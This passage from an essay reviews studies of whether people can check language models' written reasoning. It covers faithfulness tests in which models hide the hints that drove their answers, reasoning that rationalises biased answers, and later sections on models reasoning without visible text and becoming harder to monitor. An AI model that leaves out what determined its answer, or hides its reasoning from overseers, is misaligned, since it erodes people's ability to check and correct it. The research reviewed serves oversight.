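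It may not even show that the graph's layout helped. All three interactive displays kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and used matching colours for the same quantity. The plain text did none of this. All three did significantly better than plain text but did not differ significantly from each other. A summary of the numbers next to ordinary paragraphs might have given much of the benefit.

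Another weakness of the verdict scores is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, beating the average for every display, so a display that only made people more suspicious would have raised the score too. The results for identifying the step with the error are better evidence, because students can't locate an error just by being more suspicious. On that measure, the graph beat plain text by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for the verdicts.

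Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic and p-value for verdicts, for naming the step and for time, which is probably a copying mistake. Their separate comparisons of the graph with plain text have different results for verdicts and for naming the step, both clearly significant, but none of the paired comparisons of time is significant.

They found no significant difference between the displays for any single kind of error. They take this to mean that the benefit is general, but each student saw only one example of each kind, and about 31 students used each display. That is too little data to tell whether a graph is especially good at exposing unit errors, for example.

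All four groups saw the steps, so the experiment didn't test whether showing them is better than hiding them. An undergraduate can work out the area of a bathroom floor in less than the minute these students spent on each solution. Many would have caught the mistake by solving the problem themselves, even if they had seen only the answer "600 square feet".

### Comparisons with the answer alone

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% of the time with it. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, too few to show that the reasoning did any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

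These students had passed a mathematics test to take part, so they could presumably solve many of the problems. Two larger experiments used questions that participants probably could not answer themselves.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta got half of them wrong. Only some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation. These explanations were arguments for the answer, not a record of how the model had reached it.

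Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school but probably couldn't solve such problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full chain of thought from the model DeepSeek R1, the third a summary of it, the fourth an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and the fifth arguments both for and against the answer. People earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

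| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Factual questions: with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Exam problems: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems: full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Exam problems: summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems: argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Exam problems: arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

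Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Explanations slightly increased overreliance on the factual questions, while the full chain of thought left it unchanged on the exam problems. In both experiments, reasoning had a larger effect on correct answers, which people accepted more often when they saw the reasoning.

Palod and colleagues criticize chains of thought more harshly than their figures justify. They say in their abstract that reasoning traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the full chain of thought raised acceptance only of correct answers, and overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, the same increase as with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments do look better at stopping people from accepting wrong answers, but each group judged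 only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance.

People can judge more answers correctly without catching more mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and people accept and reject answers at the same rates as in this experiment. Those who see the chain of thought would judge about 72% of answers correctly, compared with 59% for those who see only the answer. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 90% correctly but catch no mistakes.

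The most favorable result for showing reasoning comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no help, and others had advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis, and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

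Part of that lead may come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. In a different analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI was right, the reasoning still had an advantage.

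When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. If it came with only a few words, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether those words were accurate. So the reasoning may have made radiologists more accurate, but it doesn't seem to have made them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

### When are the steps checkable?

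*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such disappointing results. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it lets them verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through, a person can test the claim only by solving the maze, which is slow. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

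Most explanations in earlier research served other purposes, such as highlighting the words or facts that had most influenced the AI. Those may describe how the system works, but they don't show whether it is right. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanation made checking possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence score, without the explanation. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations made checking possible, so the pattern may look neater than it is. But their argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on language models.

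A school arithmetic solution is fairly similar to the maze, since any reader can check that 5 × 120 = 600. Only someone who knows the physics can check a physics derivation this way, because to anyone else a wrong formula looks as credible as a right one.

Fok and Weld also acknowledge a limit to the maze comparison. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through. Similarly, a wrong step in a chain of thought shows that the argument fails, but the answer may still be right.

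Even simple, completely accurate steps can make mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Some people saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price, which was the same in both cases.

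Near the end, participants saw an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who were shown the calculation could see the reason for the error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who were not shown it. They understood the model better, in that they could predict its prices, but they corrected its large mistake less. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

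Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself. In their fourth experiment, some people saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Showing the calculation again made people worse at correcting the price if they hadn't seen the message, but it made no significant difference if they had.

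In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the calculation did not appear. That fits the flight instructors' advice to estimate the answer before touching the computer. The third experiment is weaker evidence than the fourth, though, because it had no comparison group that skipped the estimate.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the reasoning appeared to help people more when they didn't know how to solve the problem. Before seeing each AI answer, they said whether they knew how.

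| What people said about the problem | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| I might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| I cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the answer had to write it down first, so they already had an answer to compare with the AI's. The reasoning could only confirm their view or lead them to abandon it. The figures in the top row probably come from very few judgements, since the problems were meant to be too hard, so the drop from 80.0% to 63.6% could be chance. But the students who judged competition mathematics could also solve many of the problems, and the reasoning didn't help them either.

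Seeing the reasoning helped people who could not solve the problem themselves. They may have noticed signs of trouble, such as hesitation or a confused argument, even though they could not check the science. They were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten if they had guessed.

### Mistakes that read well

People can use such signs only when the writing contains them. In the experiment with factual questions, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readable steps should help in this way, because the reader needs no outside knowledge to see that the figures don't support the conclusion. Yet people still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradicting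 explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in particular questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. With an explanation, only 27.6% did. Links to sources worked better than explanations at reducing overreliance. When Kim and colleagues added links to answers without explanations, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, and acceptance of correct ones rose. Unlike explanations, sources let people check an answer against something the system didn't write, but most people never clicked on a link.

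*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws readers notice. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgement about a moral situation, with a picture, a short text and a chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound. In others, they had removed an important premise, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error |
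|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Something important left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six models. In the spreadsheet experiment in the previous section, however, a formula that left out a variable was among the easiest errors to find. An inspector can tell from a spreadsheet's labelled rows what should be there, while someone reading a fluent paragraph has to think of the missing point unprompted.

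People reported fewer errors when confident phrases such as "it is evident that" replaced more cautious ones, although they did not say that they trusted the system more. Those who agreed with the AI's verdict also reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, but because they answered the question about errors first, finding an error may instead have made people less likely to agree. The study shows which flaws readers miss, but it had no group that saw only the verdict, so it cannot show whether readers would be better off without the reasoning.

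In the exam experiment, people were poor judges of whether the reasoning helped them. They accepted 86.7% of the answers after rating a chain of thought as helpful and 35.6% after rating it as unhelpful, but their accuracy was lower when they had rated it as helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). They most often gave the helpful rating to the arguments written afterwards, which came from another model that had played no part in finding the answer. Visible "thinking" can affect people even when there is nothing to check. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and their sense of how trustworthy and empathetic it was depended on whether it displayed thoughts before replying and what kind of thoughts they were.

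This problem could grow as models improve. Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models, using other AI systems in place of human readers. The most accurate models tended to score lowest on how well their explanations helped a reader judge the answer, and the difference was mainly in the wrong answers. They also followed two small models, one of them Tulu3.1-8B, through their training, which included a stage where developers train a model on people's preferences between possible responses. Without an explanation, the AI readers accepted some of Tulu3.1-8B's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The share of these answers that they rejected after reading an explanation fell from 71.7% before the preference stage to 60.2% after it.

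Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Another possibility is that a better model has stopped making the easy mistakes, so the ones that remain may be harder to spot however they are written. Rewording the explanations or adding honest statements of confidence did not reliably help readers spot mistakes. The methods that worked added something from outside the original explanation, such as other attempts at the same problem or a fact check.

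### Reasoning too long to read

The solutions in the experiment with four displays had at most seven steps, far fewer than in a chain of thought for a hard problem. Students reading plain text took about 65 seconds per solution, or roughly 12 seconds a step. At that pace, 97 steps would take 19 minutes. The real time would probably be longer, because later steps can depend on something several pages earlier.

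Longer reasoning also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a careful reader wrongly objects to one correct step in a hundred. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false objection is about 5% with five correct steps and about 62% with 97. After a few false objections, a reader may well stop objecting.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example of a model's reasoning. Several found it too long, repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble connecting conclusions to the statements they relied on, especially where the model had revised its earlier reasoning, and they wanted outside information to check the claims against.

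The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that maps long reasoning. It splits the text into sentences, identifies the earlier steps each one relies on, and automatically flags possible errors. One view shows the steps as circles along a line, with red arcs from a suspect step to the later ones it affects. Another groups the steps into sections with short summaries. The original text is available beside both views.

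In one trial, a mathematics student who knew little about AI used the tool on a calculation with 97 steps. She started from the final answer, which the tool had marked as depending on an error, and followed the red lines back to the source without reading all the steps in order. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands digit, but then had not reduced that digit.

She also noticed that some steps the tool had marked as wrong had little effect later, because the model had gone back and tried to correct them. Unlike a short worked solution, long reasoning often includes false starts, so a reader who finds a mistake still has to work out whether the model fixed it.

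The opposite happened in a second trial, on a question about a baseball player's statistics. The model recalled a figure and marked it as uncertain, but later steps used it as fact without any new evidence. Someone who read only the last page would have seen no sign that the figure was uncertain.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. No comparison group read the plain text, so these ratings show that people liked the tool, but not whether it helped them find more errors.

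The automatic flags need checking as well. In a test on 13 chains of thought containing 2,030 sentences, ReasonDiag flagged about 80% of the wrong steps, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this because a reader can dismiss a false alarm but may never find an unflagged error. That seems reasonable for a reader who can judge the flagged steps. One who can't would have to trust either the model or the tool. The map can also become unreadable when many steps depend on each other. In such cases, one participant said, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

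A simpler way to deal with length is to show a summary. In the exam experiment, people who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than those who saw the full chain of thought, but also fewer correct ones. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 51.8% with the summary and 61.7% with the full text. These differences are too small to settle which is better. But a summary can hide mistakes. A different model wrote the summaries in that experiment, and if it left out or tidied up the faulty step, readers could not have found the error there.

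## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

An E6B calculates only through the position of its scales, so if a pilot sets a fuel flow of 9 gallons an hour instead of 8, the fuel for a 2.5-hour flight comes out at 22.5 gallons instead of 20.

A language model can reach an answer without using the steps it has written. Suppose it has written that 220 nautical miles at 88 knots takes 2.5 hours, and is about to state the fuel used at 8 gallons an hour. Its input contains both the original question and the 2.5 it has just written. It may multiply 2.5 by 8, or it may get 20 directly from the question, in which case it would have answered 20 whatever time it had written. Both methods produce the same text, so a reader can't tell from it which one the model used.

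Most of a model's calculation does not appear in its written reasoning. A large model can perform hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations to produce one token, and the reader sees only a word or part of a word. The written text is still part of the calculation, because each token can affect everything the model writes after it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reports what determined the answer. People's written work can be unfaithful too, as the flight plan on Flight 407 was after the first officer corrected the weight but not the speeds. A language model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even when no one has altered it.

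### How do researchers test faithfulness?

Researchers can't simply look up what determined an answer, so they change something and see whether the answer changes too. One kind of test adds a hint. With the fuel problem, it would go like this:

1. Ask the model to choose between 12, 16, 20 and 28 gallons. It chooses 20.
2. Ask again, but add that a professor thinks the answer is 12.
3. If the model now chooses 12, the hint has changed its answer.
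4. Read the new chain of thought. If it justifies 12 gallons with a groundspeed of 145 knots and never mentions the professor, it has left out what decided the answer.

The score is the share of chains that mention the hint, counting only the cases where the hint changed the answer.

In the other kind of test, a researcher edits the reasoning, for example by changing "2.5 hours" to "3.5 hours", and lets the model continue. If it answers 28 gallons, it used the written figure. If it still answers 20, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake, and it is hard to tell which. Researchers can also delete a step, or cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once.

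A chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other. The model may use every figure it writes, so editing any of them changes the answer. It may still not mention the professor who made it choose those figures.

Both kinds of test date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in the prompt to push the model towards a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model gave that answer but explained it in other ways.

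Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning instead. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while its algebra score rose from 28% to 43% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

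In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% but left the question unchanged. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Two further tests suggest that the content of the reasoning can matter. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact phrasing.

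On seven of the eight sets, written reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed a 13-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on addition, models relied less on their written steps as they got larger and as the sums got easier. A model that can already answer the question needs the written steps less. But these are inferences from behaviour, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to check what the model was doing.

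### Do reasoning models mention the hint?

One might expect models trained to reason at length to leave out less, but they still frequently omitted hints they had relied on when Yanda Chen and colleagues tested them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The omissions were more common on harder tasks, according to a summary by Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*

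*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test of 12 reasoning models. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied between models from the same developer, with the older DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on a judgment about whether a passage acknowledges the hint. A language model made that judgment for the main figures. A second automatic method gave GPT-OSS-120B 94.7% instead of 84.9%, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 71.9% instead of 81.0%. The figures are precise enough to show that most of these models usually mention the hint and that none always does, but not to rank two models that are ten points apart.

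*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the word "unfaithful" for reasoning that leaves out a hint, since such reasoning may be incomplete but accurate in what it states. To test this, the researchers had three models answer the same questions many times and checked whether any of the chains mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it at least once in 16 tries on close to 90% of questions, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a piece of metadata, more tries hardly increased how often the models mentioned it.

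Written reasoning can be incomplete without being false. On Flight 143, the crew's written sum showed exactly how they got their answer, but not that 1.77 was a figure in pounds. However, a person using a chatbot normally reads one chain of thought, not 16, so they can miss an influence that another attempt might have mentioned.

### Answering no to a question and its opposite

The hint tests are artificial, since few people include a professor's wrong answer in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reversed the first, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The right answer was yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

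One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example that Arcuschin and colleagues print, its written reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its written reasoning was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

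The models answered each question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of 4,834 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 652 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 359 | 7.42% |
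| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 316 | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 18 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 2 | 0.04% |

The models trained to reason at length did far better here, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its thinking limit was 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the longer limit, it made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

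The main findings held when Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the test with places at almost the same longitude, which helps answer the objection that comparing latitudes across continents is an odd thing to ask. Another possible explanation is that reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls, and that the written reasoning really does produce the wrong answer from the wrong facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of the results, partly because they found signs of the bias inside the model before it had started to reason, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

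The researchers found these contradictions only because they had both answers. Someone who asks one question and reads one chain of thought can still judge the argument. The remark about continents is a poor argument, and a reader with a map could reject it. If the model had supported its answer with a wrong release date for a film, a reader would have to look up the date to catch the error.

### Correcting one wrong step

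On an E6B, moving a misplaced wind mark corrects the heading. Bao and Carpuat tested whether correcting a language model's reasoning similarly corrects its translation. They had two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate English sentences into seven languages, with 100 sentences for each. Another language model, GPT-5.2, flagged at least one error in 72.8% of Qwen's reasoning chains and 80.1% of Ministral's.

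In one case, Qwen was translating a chick's down into Spanish. It wrote in its reasoning that the word was *plumilla*, which means a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and then used *plumilla* in the translation. The mistake in the reasoning seems to have caused the one in the translation.

To test whether such mistakes were the cause, Bao and Carpuat edited the flagged step in the reasoning and told the same model to translate using the edited version. In one version they put a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" before the wrong step, and in another they deleted the step. These edits removed 41–60% of the flagged problems for Ministral, depending on the edit and the language, but fewer than 7% for Qwen.

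Some of the flagged steps weren't errors, and editing a harmless step can't improve anything. Bilingual checkers confirmed only half of the flagged errors in Spanish. But they confirmed 93.1% in Urdu, where the small edits to Qwen's reasoning still fixed under 1%.

Bao and Carpuat take the results as a sign of limited faithfulness. That is plausible, but deleting a wrong step doesn't supply the right word. If Qwen hasn't learned *plumón*, it will probably write *plumilla* again. The errors in the reasoning and the translation would then have the same cause, rather than one causing the other. Qwen's chains also averaged 39 sentences, about twice as long as Ministral's, so the wrong word may have remained elsewhere in the text.

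The written text could influence Qwen's answer when it contained something the model needed. Supplying reasoning that led to the correct translation eliminated 72–84% of the model's problems, but striking out one bad line had almost no effect. A user who finds a wrong step in a chatbot's translation is better off correcting the translation itself, because pointing out the step may not fix it.

### Can people tell which step led to which?

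In the tests so far, researchers used experiments to find out what influenced the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could tell by reading the reasoning.

Researchers took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 simple mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence, called the target, after each removal. The models were set to make no random choices, so if the target's meaning changed, the removal must have caused it. The researchers then marked four sentences before the target, only one of which had this effect, and asked people to pick it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

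One problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four options, the first two shortened:

- A: James is doing sprints
- B: the problem gives the number of sprints and their length, 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, even though B contains the 60 metres. Without remark C, the model started a sentence about what it should find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. Removing B made no such difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

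Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 of these questions and got an average of 29% right. That is 14 or 15 correct answers, compared with 12 or 13 from guessing. The best score was 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, nor did those who had seen AI reasoning before, and taking longer over a question didn't help. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time.

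People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. They may have kept choosing sentences like B, which are relevant to the target but didn't affect it.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take such texts at face value. Their result is discouraging for readers who treat the text as a record of how the model worked. It also casts some doubt on diagrams that link each step to the earlier ones it relies on, including the graph that helped Zhou and colleagues' students. Such a diagram can correctly show that an area depends on a width without showing what made the model write the area.

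But the experiment counted a removal if it changed the next sentence, even if the result stayed the same, so it measures something narrower than whether the reasoning produced the answer. In another question, the model had to find 25% of 16. With the sentence "Let me calculate 25% of 16" in place, it divided 16 by 4. Without it, the model started to multiply by 0.25, which also gives 4. Most people got that question right, but someone who got it wrong could still have checked the arithmetic just as well.

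The test also misses redundant influences. If a fact appears twice and either mention is enough, removing one changes nothing, so the test counts neither as an influence. The problems were also easy, so the models may not have needed much of the text. Levy and colleagues chose them so that participants could follow the mathematics, and they expect similar results elsewhere. I am reluctant to assume that for a long calculation in which a later line needs an earlier figure.

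### When the model has to write

Some problems are too long for a model to solve in a single pass, so it has to keep partial results in the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, states in an issue brief that standard models "cannot perform long sequences of reasoning" without a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups, argues for reading the reasoning partly for this reason. If the model can't finish the task without the text, the text must contain some of the steps that produced the answer.

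A reader can then find real errors in the written reasoning, as the mathematics student did when she traced the 97-step calculation with ReasonDiag. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results are consistent with this, since the model needed its reasoning most on those problems and its answers depended most on that reasoning.

Researchers at OpenAI argue that a model's written reasoning can be useful even if no one has proved it completely faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure how well a reader can use the reasoning to predict something specific about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's accompanying article, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reports that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking only at actions and final outputs. This is indirect evidence about calculation errors, because looking for a plan to cheat is different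 from looking for a misplaced decimal point.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can leave out what the reader wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from the reason it gave its answer. For example, a model might need to write out a long fuel calculation but still leave out why it used one wind forecast rather than another.

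For many purposes, though, the reader doesn't need to know how the model got its answer. If a proof's starting points are true and every step follows, its conclusion is true, even if the model reached it some other way and wrote the proof afterwards. Likewise, if a solution multiplies 5 feet by 120 inches and calls the result square feet, the argument is wrong whether or not that line produced the answer.

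So the first of the four conditions suggested earlier, that the display shows the calculation that produced the answer, is too strict when the reader can check a complete argument. This condition matters more when the reasons support the answer without proving it, as in a medical diagnosis. A radiologist may agree with every sentence in a model's explanation and still need to know whether something unmentioned, such as a remark in the referral letter, determined the model's answer.

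A wrong step in a model's reasoning is also weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a wrong step on an E6B. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases where models reached correct answers to hard mathematics problems through clearly illogical steps. When asked about those steps separately, the same models classified them as illogical. Bao and Carpuat's checkers examined 30 Spanish translations and confirmed 29 errors in the reasoning behind them, but 24 of the translations had no major error.

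### Harder problems without visible working

Models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down, so they need the written text less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, traces part of this increase to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to a model's design also improve this ability.

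They also found that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what appears in their reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how much the text reveals, but expect that monitoring models through their reasoning will get harder as the models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on perplexity and reaches much the same view.

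If this is right, developers can't simply stop causing the problem, because better next-token prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable.

For Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them write any reasoning. The best result was equivalent to about three minutes of human reasoning, and the trend pointed to 25 minutes by 2030. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on tests in which models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The two tests used different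 questions, so the times aren't directly comparable, but progress seems to have been much quicker than Redwood's trend suggested.

Astra's design may partly explain this. According to draganover, it is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same internal layers several times before producing a token. That would allow more steps of work between written words. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. She points out that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who, in the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, asked developers to report such changes. In its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI did report a decrease in how much the model's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour.

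A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use what it writes. On one set of logic questions, written reasoning raised the score of Lanham and colleagues' model only from 42% to 43%, but editing that reasoning changed the model's answers more than on any other question set except algebra. Still, a model that can answer without the text has less need to work out its answer there.

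This complicates the comparison with the E6B. A wind problem takes a pilot a minute or two, so a model like Astra probably doesn't need to write anything to solve it. People can check short calculations most easily, but those are the ones a model is least likely to need to write out. When a model does need to write out its reasoning, the reasoning may be too long to read.

### What users get to read

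Many users never see the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main companies offer developers who build on their models. OpenAI provides a summary of the reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's interface lets developers choose the full text, a summary or nothing, and the default for its Fable and Mythos models is nothing. Google displays the model's thinking beside the response in Agent Studio, a developer console.

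Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read everything it writes, so Levy and colleagues used DeepSeek and Qwen. They could not extend their test to ChatGPT or Claude because they had no direct access to those models' reasoning.

A summary of the reasoning is one step further from the calculation, because the model didn't use it to reach its answer. If the summary contains a wrong figure, the user can't tell whether the model calculated with that figure or the error came in afterwards. The user also can't change a step in the summary to see how the answer changes. But if the summary includes enough of the steps, the user can still check whether they support the answer.

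The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish the full text of a model's reasoning, because developers might then feel pressure to make it presentable, and training a model to write presentable reasoning could make the reasoning less faithful. The forum would rather keep the text authentic for the developers who monitor it. That may be sensible for catching misbehaviour, but it leaves anyone deciding whether to trust a particular answer with less to check.

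## Can the hidden part of the calculation be made visible?

Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, including the parts of the calculation it doesn't write down. But nobody chose those numbers to mean anything, so a full record of them is about as hard to interpret as a list of every voltage inside a pocket calculator. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the numbers stand for.

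### Activations, features and circuits

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer adjusts the list. GPT-J, a fairly small model, has 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so it produces more than 100,000 activations per token, not counting those inside the layers.

Single units in a layer seldom have one clear meaning, because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that occur when the text involves something specific, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. A circuit is a group of features that influence one another and together perform a task, such as adding two numbers.

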